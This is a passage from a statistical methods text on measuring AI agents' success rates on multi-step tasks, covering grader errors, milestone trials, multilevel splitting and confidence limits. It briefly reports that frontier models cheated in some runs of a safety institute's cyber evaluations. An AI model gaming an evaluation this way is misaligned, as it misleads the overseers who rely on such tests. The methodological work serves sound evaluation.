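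People can also make more progress through the steps of a task without completing it more often. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the group with models got through the step. But only 4 of 77 people in that group (5.2 percent) completed the core workflow, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other. The trial had too few completions to rule out a substantial effect in either direction, and it did not show that better progress through the steps consistently led to more completed work.

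### How grader error compounds

A pass or fail grade can be wrong, and these errors compound when the step success rates are multiplied. If a grader wrongly fails 2 percent of correct steps, an agent that never makes a mistake will have an estimated success rate of only 67 percent on a 20-step task. Keeping that estimate above 95 percent requires a grader that wrongly fails less than about 0.26 percent of correct steps.

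The loss can be smaller if the evaluator grades whole runs and the errors fall on the same runs. For instance, a grader might reject a date format that the agent uses throughout 2 percent of its runs. Those runs fail at the first step and the others pass every step, so the measured success rate is 98 percent. Testing each step in separate trials doesn't reduce the loss this way, because the evaluator multiplies in the 2 percent loss for every step.

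Graders also pass work that should fail. Let f be the share of correct attempts that the grader fails, and g the share of incorrect attempts that it passes. When the evaluator tests a step separately, an agent with a true success rate of p has a measured rate of

m = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of successful steps (f = 0.02) and wrongly passes 10% of failed ones (g = 0.10). An agent with a true success rate of 0.95 per step then has a measured rate of 0.936, and its product over ten steps falls from 0.60 to 0.52. An agent with a true rate of 0.50 has a measured rate of 0.54, and its product rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The errors cancel at a true rate of 0.83, so this grader understates agents above that rate and overstates agents below it. An evaluator could therefore wrongly conclude that a dangerous task is beyond a strong agent's reach, or that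 a useful task is within a weak agent's reach.

An evaluator who knows f and g can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (m − g)/(1 − f − g).

With m = 0.936, this gives 0.836/0.88, or 0.95 again. In practice f and g are estimates from a limited number of graded attempts, and errors in them carry over into the corrected rate.

### Testing the grader

Before grading any agent, the evaluator can run three tests on each step's grader, which come from *APIFlow-Bench*:

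1. **An empty attempt must fail.** The grader runs on the starting state, before the agent has done anything. For a step in the middle of a workflow, this is the prepared state with the earlier steps done. A pass means that the grader is giving credit for something that was already there.
2. **The reference solution must pass.** If it fails, either the solution or the grader is wrong, and no agent's result on the step means much until the evaluator has found out which.
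3. **A corrupted solution must fail.** The evaluator takes the reference solution and spoils the evidence that the grader is supposed to check.

The corrupted solution exposes faulty graders that the other tests miss. Suppose the step is to produce correct estimates, but the grader only checks that a results file exists. It correctly fails the empty attempt and passes the reference solution. But if the evaluator changes one estimate in the reference file, the grader still passes it, which reveals the problem. If the grader makes several checks, the evaluator should corrupt the evidence for each one in turn, because a check that never fails anything can go unnoticed among others that work.

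Graders that pass all three tests can still be wrong. A reviewer tried to make the finished grader of *APIFlow-Bench* reject correct solutions and accept wrong answers, and found six flaws, all implementation errors. A reference solution shows only one way to be correct, and a simple text comparison that expects 48210 will reject 48,210. The evaluator can also check the grader against the successful runs collected when dividing the workflow. Each run should pass every step, and if one does not, either the grader is wrong or the step is unnecessary.

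Running graders on agents' real attempts reveals more faults. For each KNOWS task, a person first made a finished product by hand, and Claude Code drafted a grading program. The drafts always contained mistakes or missed some checks, so the person corrected each program until it graded the handmade product properly. Gill and colleagues then ran the programs on Comet's output and found and fixed more problems. Building a task, including its grader, took about 9 to 18 hours of expert work.

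None of these tests will reliably reveal an error rate as low as 2 percent. If a grader wrongly fails 2 percent of correct attempts at random, an evaluator needs 149 correct attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong failure.

### Model graders and human checks

A program can check that a file exists or that a number lies within a tolerance. Evaluators often use a language model for questions a program can't easily judge, such as whether a diagnosis is sound or an image suits its topic. KNOWS uses both methods, and for some checks it also has a model recheck failures the program finds. This makes the grading less likely to fail correct work, but it gives incorrect work another chance to pass.

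Cost is the other reason to use a model. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single replication attempt, while their model grader cost about $66. The model ranks the submitted files by relevance and reads only the top ten, so it can miss evidence in the rest. The researchers tested it against their own grading of replications of five papers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were deserved with the share of deserving work that it passed, was 0.83 out of 1. They say the model is less accurate than an expert and may grade the same work differently a second time.

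Single figures for accuracy are hard to use in a product estimate. An expert who had not written the KNOWS graders agreed with 82 percent of a sample of 100 grades, and with 89 percent of another 100 that came only from models. The second figure looks much better, but some agreement arises by chance, especially when most grades are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

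Kappa was 0.64 for the mixed sample and 0.69 for the model grades, a much smaller difference. The implied agreement expected by chance is about 50 percent for the mixed sample and 65 percent for the model grades. Neither kappa nor the agreement rate separates wrong passes from wrong failures, and an evaluator needs the rate of each error to know whether the product of the step success rates is too high or too low.

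Human spot checks can supply them. For each step, a reviewer examines one random sample of the attempts that the grader passed and another of those it failed. If a share a of the passes are wrong and a share b of the failures are wrong, the corrected success rate is

m(1 − a) + (1 − m)b.

For example, suppose an agent's measured rate is 0.80, and the reviewer finds that 5 percent of the passes and 10 percent of the failures are wrong. The corrected rate is 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78. Over ten such steps, the correction lowers the product from 0.11 to 0.08. The shares a and b depend on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the grader, so the evaluator should sample again for a different agent. An evaluator who sampled only the failures, as one might to find out what went wrong, would find the grader's harsh mistakes but none of its lenient ones.

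The reviewer should not be the person who wrote the grader, and should judge the step before seeing the grader's verdict. It also helps to read the record of the agent's actions, because the final state may not show how the agent reached it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models cheated in about 8 to 14 percent of runs in AISI's cyber evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Whether a shortcut counts as a pass depends on the success criterion, so the evaluator should set the rule before looking at the results and apply it to every run.

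## Measuring each step's success rate

The most direct way to measure conditional success rates is to count whole runs, as in the data-analysis example. But some runs fail at each step, so too few may reach the late steps to measure their success rates.

### The milestone method

The milestone method of Phuong and colleagues gets around this problem by starting trials at the late steps directly. For each step, the evaluator:

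1. sets up an environment as if the agent had already completed the earlier steps;
2. starts the agent in that environment several times;
3. stops each trial when the agent passes the step, fails it or runs out of budget;
4. records the fraction of trials that passed.

Phuong and colleagues ran ten trials per step. They divided one task, "Implement paper", into four milestones, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten trials at every milestone. Running the task from start to finish would have shown only that the agents failed at the first milestone. Højmark and colleagues later ran 100 trials per step on ten tasks, most from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that agents answer using tools.

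### Where the starting states come from

The measured rate depends on the states from which the trials start. There are three main sources:

| Source of starting states | What the evaluator measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole runs that reach the step | The conditional success rate itself | Few runs reach late steps |
| A reference state written by a person | Success from one clean solution | The agent's own work may look different |
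| States saved from the agent's passing trials | Success from the agent's own work | Few distinct states if few trials pass |

**Whole runs** give the right rate for each step by definition, provided the evaluator counts only runs that passed every earlier step. Including the other runs can change the rate a lot when agents carry on after a failure. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 chains of related bugs in Python projects, nearly all three bugs long. In one mode, the agent works through a chain in a single copy of the code and goes on to the next bug whether or not it fixed the last. In one of the three agent setups, seven models fixed an average of 60.0 percent of first bugs, 35.4 percent of second bugs and 20.6 percent of third bugs. These rates multiply to 4.4 percent, but the models fixed every bug in 18.7 percent of chains. The product is far too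 low because many attempts at the later bugs followed an earlier failure.

**A reference state** is available even if the agent has never passed the earlier steps. Phuong and colleagues used such states, which also give every agent the same starting point. But a person has to build one for each step, and it may not fit the way the agent works. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking the Residual* that an agent's valid solution to one step may be incompatible with a later state built from a reference solution. In the data-analysis example, the reference might store the estimates in a spreadsheet, while the agent always writes them to a database. Trials from the reference state would then measure how often the agent can plot estimates from a spreadsheet, which it never does in the full task.

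**Saved states** keep the agent's own choices. Højmark and colleagues started trials from a random sample of the agent's attempts that had passed the previous milestones. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a working system for agents that operate desktop software. It saves the state whenever an attempt passes a milestone, and later attempts resume from that state in separate copies of the environment. The system can keep several states per milestone, which matters because a single one may be unusually good or bad.

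### What to restore

Peng and colleagues ask evaluators to declare four things about each starting point: the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, the information it receives, and its budget for the step. A mismatch in any of them can change the success rate.

The environment includes running programs and the agent's tools, as well as files, logins and records. If the agent installed a plotting library while fitting the model, a trial of the plot step that starts without it gives the agent extra work.

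The visible history includes the conversation so far and any notes or summaries the agent keeps as memory. The NorthCUA system saves a snapshot of the workspace and a record of the completed work, useful findings and remaining goals. Restoring the files alone may be enough for some agents but not for others. When Jin and colleagues let agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next, the average success rate per bug barely changed, from 36.5 to 36.9 percent, but GPT-5.5's rate rose from 42.2 to 46.8 percent.

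A reference state has no real history of the agent doing the earlier steps. The evaluator can start the agent with an empty conversation and a description of the work so far, or write a transcript in which the agent appears to have done that work. The two methods test different things, and neither reproduces what the agent would remember from its own run.

Instructions can also give away part of the task. An agent prompted with "the model is fitted, now check its residuals" doesn't have to work out what to do next, as it would in a whole run. Requests for intermediate answers can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues asked the agent to submit solutions at certain points so that they could grade the milestones. If an evaluator does this in step trials but not in whole runs, the agent is doing a different task in each.

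Finally, the agent should have only the budget it would have left when it reached the step in a full run. If a full run is limited to 100 million tokens and the agent has used 70 million before a step, testing that step with the full 100 million will probably overstate the agent's chance of success. If trials start from saved states, the evaluator can store the remaining budget with the files.

### The bias of clean states

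Agents often pass a step while leaving behind a flaw that its grader does not detect. Suppose this is true of 20 percent of the runs that pass step 2. The agent then passes step 3 in 90 percent of trials from clean states, but in only 30 percent from flawed ones. The conditional success rate of step 3 is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

An evaluator who starts every trial from a clean reference state will measure 0.90 instead. Starting only from clean states overstates the step's success rate by the share of flawed states times the difference between the success rates from clean and flawed states, which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

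Flawed runs fail more often than clean ones, so they become rarer among the survivors. Of 100 runs that reach step 3, 20 of them flawed, 72 clean runs and 6 flawed ones pass it, so only 8 percent of the runs that reach step 4 are flawed. If clean and flawed runs pass step 4 at the same rates as step 3, its conditional rate is 0.85, and the chance of passing both steps is 0.67. Measuring both steps from clean states would give 0.81. Making 20 percent of the starting states flawed at every later step would overcorrect, giving 0.61.

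*ChainSWE* shows how such flaws arise in real code. While fixing one bug, an agent also rewrote three unrelated files. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed. In another chain, the human fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed because the other three changes were missing, even though the agent had edited the right file for the bug it was then fixing. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, missing changes were about nine times as common as unwanted ones.

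Researchers compared agents that worked through a chain of bugs on top of their own earlier patches with agents that started each bug from code already containing the human fixes for the earlier ones. The average success rate per bug was 36.5 percent when agents built on their own patches and 58.9 percent when they started from the human-fixed code. With the human-fixed code, the success rate tended to rise along the chain, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves.

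The gap of 22 percentage points overstates the bias in a conditional success rate, because it includes attempts made after the agent had failed to fix an earlier bug. Comparing complete chains avoids this problem. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0 percent of chains when they started each bug from human-fixed code, and in 17.0 percent when they built on their own work.

Jin and colleagues also reran failed attempts, this time starting from code in which humans had fixed the earlier bugs. Of 663 failures on second and third bugs, 318 became successes, and the researchers attribute those 318 failures to the agents' earlier patches. But an agent's results vary between attempts, so some of the 318 might have succeeded on a second try from the same flawed code. Separating the two explanations would take repeated trials from both the agent-patched and the human-fixed code.

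*SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports a larger gap, between separate software tasks, each in a fresh environment, and continuous work on one codebase. Agents score about 80 percent or higher on the separate tasks, while the best continuous score is 38 percent. Peng and colleagues note that these are scores on individual milestones, and that an evaluator would still have to combine them before comparing the result with success on a whole task.

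Clean states can also make a step harder. In one setup, GPT-5.5 completed 25 of the 100 chains when building on its own patches and 23 when building on human-fixed code. The difference could be due to chance, but Jin and colleagues suggest that a correct earlier fix can leave context that helps with the next bug.

### When rates carry over to whole runs

A safety test that needs only an upper bound on the agent's success rate can start each step from a clean state, as long as clean states are easier than the states the agent reaches by itself. Estimating the actual success rate requires a stricter form of the transport assumption, that the agent's success rate on each step is the same from both kinds of state.

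Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list three ways the assumption can fail. The prepared states may differ from those the agent reaches, several attempts may share a hidden cause, or the agent may improve from one attempt to the next. A hidden cause can make the product of the step rates too low, like the shared coin toss in Lin and colleagues' example. Suppose 10 percent of companies have a weak password policy, and an agent always passes two steps of a simulated attack at those companies and always fails both elsewhere. If the evaluator picks a new company at random for every trial, each step's success rate is 10 percent and the product is 1 percent. But a whole run stays at one company, so the agent passes both steps in 10 percent of runs.

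Saved states solve this particular problem. Every state in which the agent has passed step 1 comes from a company with a weak policy, so the agent always passes step 2 from there. The product is then 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, which is correct.

An evaluator can check the transport assumption at early steps, which many whole runs reach. Suppose 80 whole runs reach step 3 and 62 pass it, while 90 of 100 trials started from a reference state pass. The rates differ by 12.5 percentage points, just over twice the standard error of 5.5 points, so the reference state is probably too easy. With only 20 whole runs at that step, the same difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement at early steps is encouraging, but it does not show that the rates match at later steps, which few whole runs reach.

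Peng and colleagues propose this comparison for every step. They caution that a gap at one step may have been caused by an earlier step, because damage done early in a run can go unnoticed until much later.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting is a systematic way to use saved states. In its simplest form, the evaluator fixes the milestones in advance and proceeds as follows:

1. Run N trials of step 1 from the beginning of the workflow.
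2. Save the state of every trial that passes, at the moment it reaches the milestone.
3. Draw N starting states at random from the saved ones, allowing repeats.
4. Run one trial of the next step from each, with fresh randomness.
5. Repeat from point 2 until the last step, then multiply the fractions that passed.

Here is an invented example with N = 200:

| Step | Trials | Passes | Fraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
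| 1 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |

The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0075. If that is the true rate, 200 whole runs would produce 1.5 successes on average, while testing the steps separately gives at least 30 passes at every step.

Splitting also accounts for hidden flaws without the evaluator having to detect them. In the earlier example, about 20 percent of the states saved after step 2 are flawed, so about the same share of step 3 trials start from them. After step 3, the flawed share falls to about 8 percent, as it does in whole runs.

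To see why the method is right on average, take a workflow with two steps. Suppose K of the N trials pass step 1, and let v₁, …, v_K be the agent's chances of passing step 2 from the K saved states. Trials that start from randomly drawn states pass step 2 with an average probability of (v₁ + … + v_K)/K. Multiplying by the fraction that passed step 1 gives

K/N × (v₁ + … + v_K)/K = (v₁ + … + v_K)/N.

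This is an average over all N original trials, in which each trial that failed step 1 counts as zero. Its expected value is the probability that the agent passes both steps. The same argument extends to any number of steps. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result, for any number of trials, for versions that choose the levels during the simulation.

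The method comes from physics. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces it to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), Kahn and Harris used it in the 1950s to study particle transmission, and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth used it to study the shapes of polymer molecules. Few researchers took it up again until the 1990s.

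Subset simulation, which Au and Beck published in 2001, also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it produces new starting points by making small random changes to the samples that have passed a level. It keeps a changed sample only if it still passes, and it accepts or rejects changes by a rule that preserves the original probabilities. This works when the inputs follow a known probability distribution, as the loads on a simulated bridge might. Nobody has such a distribution for the workspaces an agent produces. An evaluator who edited a saved workspace could not tell how likely the agent was to have produced the edited version, so copying real workspaces is safer.

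*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often wireless networks fail to recover from disruptions. The paper requires a simulator that can pause a run and resume it from the same state, and each resumed run must use independent randomness. An agent's environment has to meet both requirements too.

A virtual machine snapshot mostly meets the restart requirement, but it does not restore records on an outside server, and a saved login may have expired. Copies of a state do not continue independently if the harness replays stored model responses, because every copy then does the same thing. The copies should also have the same randomness as whole runs, because raising the model's sampling temperature to make them more varied would change the agent under test.

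### How splitting goes wrong

If no trial passes a step, there are no states to copy, and López and Azarbahram's procedure returns an estimate of zero. At a step with a 2 percent success rate, 50 trials have a 36 percent chance of producing no passes. Zero is a poor estimate on its own, but the average of the estimates is right only if it includes the zeros. An evaluator who keeps only the attempts that reach the end will overestimate the success rate.

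To make this less likely, López and Azarbahram keep running trials at each level until they have enough attempts and enough passes, or the budget runs out. The minimum number of attempts matters because an evaluator who stops at the first pass and reports one divided by the number of trials will overestimate the rate. At a true success rate of 10 percent, this estimate averages 26 percent.

Splitting can also go wrong when a few trials pass, because all later trials then descend from a few states. Suppose only three trials pass step 2, and the evaluator runs 100 trials of step 3 from copies of them. As before, each state has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the agent passes step 3 in 90 percent of trials from clean states and 30 percent from flawed ones. The rate that the evaluator can expect to measure depends on the three states:

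| Flawed states among the three | Probability | Expected pass rate at step 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 51.2% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 38.4% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.30 |

The average over all four cases is the correct 0.78, but no single case gives that figure. With 100 independent trials, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points. Here, the chance survival of three particular states adds a standard deviation of about 14 points, which more trials from the same states will not reduce. The evaluator needs more trials of the earlier steps so that more distinct states survive.

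Copying each saved state the same number of times also helps. If an evaluator draws 100 starts at random from 50 states, about 13 percent of the states will not be used. Using each state twice includes them all and keeps the estimate right on average.

A harder problem arises when later success depends on a rare feature of the early states. Suppose half of all trials pass step 1, but only 1 percent of the resulting states contain a password that the agent needs for step 2. If the agent always passes step 2 with the password and never without it, the true success rate is 0.5 percent. With 50 trials, there is a 78 percent chance that no saved state contains the password, which makes the estimate zero. If a saved state does contain it, the estimate is usually several times too high. Bréhier and colleagues discuss this pattern, which researchers call apparent bias. The method is right on average,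 but a few repetitions may all miss the rare cases that raise the average.

An evaluator can look for these problems by recording which original trial each later trial descends from. If all the successes at the last step trace back to one or two trials of step 1, the estimate is unreliable. The evaluator can also repeat the procedure from step 1 and compare the estimates. If they disagree, that is a clear sign of a problem, but a few estimates can agree because they all missed a rare route to success.

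### Splitting on language models

Several studies in 2026 applied splitting and related methods to language models, mostly to estimate the probability of rare outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses subset simulation to estimate how often prompts from an artificial distribution cause extremely long or repetitive responses. This distribution has a known mathematical form, so the researchers can make small changes to the prompts, which is not possible with an agent's workspace. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the internal activations of small models to estimate the chance that a particular token will be the model's top choice. These chances range from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026)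 is motivated by models that can act as agents, but it also estimates the probability of rare outputs for a fixed input.

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Højmark and colleagues had suggested for tasks that do not divide neatly into milestones, may be the method that transfers best to workflows. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use it in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* to estimate how often a model gives an unsafe response to a given prompt. They pause many responses at set points and group them by how likely each seems to become unsafe. They then continue about the same number from each group, copying responses in small groups and dropping some from large ones. Each group keeps its total probability, divided equally among the responses they continue. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they choose the groups.

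Applied to a workflow, this method would not have to discard runs that miss a milestone. Suppose an evaluator pauses 100 runs, of which 10 have passed a milestone and 90 have not, and continues 50 from each group. Each continuation from the successful group has a weight of 0.10/50 = 0.002, and each from the other group has a weight of 0.90/50 = 0.018. If 25 continuations from the successful group and one from the other reach a correct final result, the estimate is

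25 × 0.002 + 1 × 0.018 = 0.068.

Ordinary splitting would give 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 because it leaves out the run that succeeded without reaching the milestone. The weighted estimate includes such runs, but it is noisy in this example because a single success contributes more than a quarter of the total.

The NorthCUA system already has much of what splitting needs for real workflows, including snapshots, restored context and repeated attempts from each milestone. Its developers use it to collect successful examples for training, so it searches until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. To estimate a success rate with it, an evaluator would have to count every failed attempt, choose starting states at random rather than by how promising they look, and run the agent without the extra guidance that the system supplies during the search.

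## Combining the rates and stating the uncertainty

The product of the measured rates is uncertain because each rate comes from a limited number of trials. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 trials of each step in the data-analysis workflow, and the agent passes 19, 18, 12, 16, 18 and 19 of them. The product is 0.35, which is the true rate. If the agent had by chance passed 10 trials of the fit step instead of 12, the estimate would have been 0.29.

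### The variance of the product

If an agent's true success rate on a step is p, the rate measured in n independent trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When the step rates are multiplied, a measured rate that is 10 percent too high makes the product 10 percent too high, so the relevant error is the error relative to p. The relative variance is p(1 − p)/n divided by p², or (1 − p)/(np).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. When the evaluator measures the rates in separate trials, their errors are independent and the variances add:

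variance of log(product) ≈ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) + … + (1 − p_k)/(n_k p_k).

The table applies this to the example. Its last column shows how best to divide the same 120 trials.

| Step | Passes in 20 trials | (1 − p)/p | Share of the variance | Best split of 120 trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fetch | 19 | 0.053 | 4% | 11 |
| Clean | 18 | 0.111 | 9% | 17 |
| Fit | 12 | 0.667 | 54% | 40 |
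| Check | 16 | 0.250 | 20% | 25 |
| Plot | 18 | 0.111 | 9% | 16 |
| Report | 19 | 0.053 | 4% | 11 |

The third column adds up to 1.244. Dividing by 20 gives a variance of 0.062 and a standard error of 0.249 on the log scale. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so its limits are the estimate divided by and multiplied by e^0.489, or 1.63. The interval runs from 0.22 to 0.57, so after 120 trials the evaluator still can't tell whether the agent completes a quarter of its runs or half of them.

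The sum is an approximation. Benkamra, Terbeche and Tlemcani (2012), in *An allocation scheme for estimating the reliability of a parallel-series system*, use an exact formula, which for a simple chain of steps becomes

relative variance of the product = (1 + (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁)) × … × (1 + (1 − p_k)/(n_k p_k)) − 1.

In the example, this gives 0.063 instead of 0.062. The gap is larger when there are few passes. For two steps with success rates of 0.05 and 20 trials each, the exact figure is 2.8 and the approximation is 1.9.

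Both formulas require the measurement errors in the step success rates to be independent, but not the steps themselves within a whole run. That condition fails in multilevel splitting, where a step's trials start from states that earlier trials produced. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) derives an extra variance term for this case, which is zero only if the chance of success is the same from every starting state. The spread of the estimates from repeating the whole procedure includes this extra variance.

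The condition also fails if all the rates come from one set of whole runs. The fractions then cancel, as they did in the chain rule, so the product is the share of runs that passed every step and has the uncertainty of an ordinary proportion.

Repeated trials can also be less informative than they look. Suppose the evaluator wants the agent's success rate on data-analysis tasks in general, and runs 20 trials on each of 20 datasets. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulates a case of this size in which the tasks vary widely in difficulty. Treating the 400 outcomes as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. More trials on the same 20 datasets would not have reduced the error much, because most of the uncertainty came from which datasets were in the sample.

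Raising one measured rate to a power also introduces a bias. An agent whose true rate is 0.9 at each of five steps passes all five with probability 0.59. An evaluator who measures the rate once, in 20 trials, and raises the result to the fifth power will get 0.62 on average, because an overestimate raises the fifth power by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Multiplying five separately measured rates has no such bias. For a single measured rate, Milletarì and Kundu describe an unbiased alternative for k steps, the fraction of all possible sets of k trials in which every trial passed. With 18 passes in 20 trials, every trial passed in 8,568 of the 15,504 possible sets of five, so the estimate is 0.55, whereas raising 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59.

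### Dividing the trials among the steps

The fit step contributes more than half of the variance, so it deserves more trials than the fetch step. To find the best split, write a for (1 − p)/p. A step with n trials contributes a/n to the variance, and one more trial reduces this by about a/n². If that reduction were larger at one step than at another, moving a trial to the first step would lower the total. At the best split, a/n² is therefore the same everywhere, so n is proportional to the square root of a:

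n is proportional to √((1 − p)/p).

In the example, this gives the fit step 40 trials and the fetch step 11. The variance falls from 0.062 to 0.050, and the interval narrows slightly, to between 0.23 and 0.54. An equal split would need 150 trials to reach the same variance. Using fewer trials is worthwhile, but an equal split is a reasonable default when the rates are similar or unknown.

Trials of different steps rarely cost the same. If a trial of a step costs c, the best number of trials is proportional to √((1 − p)/(pc)), so a step that costs four times as much per trial as another with the same p gets half as many trials. *Optimal Sampling Schemes for Estimating System Reliability by Testing Components* (Berry, 1972) reached the same square-root rule for machine parts that are destroyed by testing. In one example, where one part cost four times as much as the other, the best plan tested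 about 35 of the expensive part and 72 of the cheaper one.

The rule depends on the rates the evaluator is trying to measure. Benkamra and colleagues solve this with two stages. The evaluator first runs pilot trials of every step, with the number per step about equal to the square root of the total budget, and then uses the pilot rates to divide the remaining trials. As the budget grows, the variance approaches that of the best split. With 120 trials, the pilot would use 10 trials per step, which is no more than any step in the example needs.

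An agent with a 0.95 success rate on a step passes all ten pilot trials 60 percent of the time, and the rule then assigns that step no further trials. If an agent fails all ten, the rule divides by zero. An evaluator can avoid both problems by adding one pass and one failure to each step's pilot count when planning the trials. The final rates can also come out slightly too high, because a step whose pilot rate was low by chance gets many more trials to correct it, while a step whose pilot rate was high by chance gets few.

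### Whether dividing the workflow saves effort

Højmark and colleagues prove that N trials of every step give an estimate with a variance no higher than that from N whole runs. Using the approximate formula, the relative variances are

(sum of (1/p_i − 1))/N for the steps and (1/P − 1)/N for whole runs,

where P is the product of the rates. If x_i = 1/p_i − 1, then 1/P is the product of all the terms 1 + x_i. Multiplying it out gives 1, plus the sum of the x_i, plus further terms that cannot be negative. So 1/P − 1 is at least as large as the sum of the x_i. In the data-analysis example the two figures are 1.85 and 1.24, so the steps have a third less variance.

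N trials of every step take more step attempts than N whole runs if each run stops at its first failure. For six steps, 20 trials of each take 120 attempts. A whole run attempts 1 + 0.95 + 0.855 + 0.513 + 0.410 + 0.369, or about 4.1, steps on average, so 20 runs take about 82 attempts, and 120 attempts would be enough for about 29 runs.

| Use of 120 step attempts | Relative variance |
|---|---:|
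| 20 trials of each step | 0.062 |
| Best split among the steps | 0.050 |
| 29 whole runs that stop at the first failure | 0.063 |
| 20 whole runs that always attempt all six steps | 0.092 |

With the same resources, dividing this workflow gains almost nothing unless the evaluator also uses the best split, and even that saves only about a fifth. Dividing it does help if failed runs would otherwise continue to the end, which may be unavoidable when nobody can grade the steps during the run. The comparison leaves out the work of building prepared states and graders. For a task that an agent completes a third of the time, whole runs are usually better because they require no assumptions about the steps.

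The result changes when success is rare. With four steps that each have a success rate of 0.2, P is 0.0016. If 400 step attempts are split into 100 trials of each step, the relative variance of the estimate is about 4 × 4/100 = 0.16, or a standard error of 40 percent of the true value. A whole run stops after 1.25 steps on average, so 400 attempts allow about 320 runs, with a relative variance of 1.95. Testing the steps separately therefore reduces the variance about twelvefold. There is also a 60 percent chance that none of the 320 whole runs would succeed.

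Dividing the task into more steps reduces the variance only up to a point. Suppose the evaluator still has 400 attempts, P is still 0.0016, and all the steps have equal success rates. Two steps give a relative variance of 0.24, four give 0.16, eight give 0.20 and sixteen give 0.32. With more steps, the agent passes each one more often, but each gets fewer trials. The variance is lowest when the success rate per step is about 0.2, whatever the value of P.

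This assumes that an attempt takes the same resources however small the step. If halving a step also halves the resources an attempt takes, adding steps keeps lowering the variance, but by less each time. Going from four steps to eight lowers it from 0.16 to 0.10, and no number of steps lowers it below 0.064. In practice, the resources needed fall somewhere between these two cases, because each trial needs a restored environment and a grader however short the step is.

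Ideally the rates would be equal, but *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) notes that levels fixed in advance seldom achieve this, and that in the worst case one level is so hard that no simulation gets past it. Some splitting algorithms therefore choose the levels as they run, using a score that measures progress. An evaluator can divide a workflow only at states that every successful run passes through, so the rates will usually be uneven.

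### Perfect scores and small counts

The variance formula uses the true success rates, but an evaluator has only measured rates to put into it. If the agent passes all 20 trials of a step, the formula gives a variance of zero for that step, even though an agent with a 0.95 success rate would pass all 20 more than a third of the time. If the agent passes all 20 trials of every step, the interval shrinks to a single point at 1.

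Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals for a success rate on simulated data. The usual 95 percent interval, based on a normal approximation, contained the true rate in only 92.5 percent of cases at 100 trials, and did worse with fewer. For a single rate, they recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard correction to the usual formula, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 20 passes in 20 trials, both intervals run from 0.84 to 1.

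Multiplying the lower ends of such intervals gives a result that is far too pessimistic, because the measured rates are unlikely to all be too high at once. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two parts that must both work. One was tested six times and the other eight, and neither failed. To be 90 percent confident in both lower limits together, an engineer can set each at 95 percent and multiply them, which gives 0.607 × 0.688 = 0.417.

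A method that Robert Buehler proposed in 1957 gives 0.681 from the same data. This is the smallest product among all the pairs of true rates that would produce a result at least this good more than 10 percent of the time. If the rates are r₁ and r₂, the chance of no failures is r₁⁶r₂⁸. For a given product r₁r₂, this chance is highest when r₂, the rate for the part with eight tests, is 1, so the smallest product that qualifies is 0.1^(1/6) = 0.681.

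The same argument works for an agent that passes all 20 trials of each of six steps. The probability of this result is the product of the six true rates, raised to the 20th power. With 95 percent confidence, the product is therefore at least 0.05^(1/20), or 0.86, the same limit as for 20 successful whole runs. Multiplying six separate 95 percent limits would give a lower limit of 0.41.

When the results are less tidy, a computer has to search for the smallest product, and stopping the search early makes the limit too optimistic. In Li's example, a search that stopped at the pair (0.85, 0.85) would report 0.7225. A rule that reported this number would be right less than 89 percent of the time, short of the required 90 percent. Li's algorithm divides the possible rates into regions and always keeps a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest product, so it can stop at any time and still report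 a valid limit.

### What a prior does to a product

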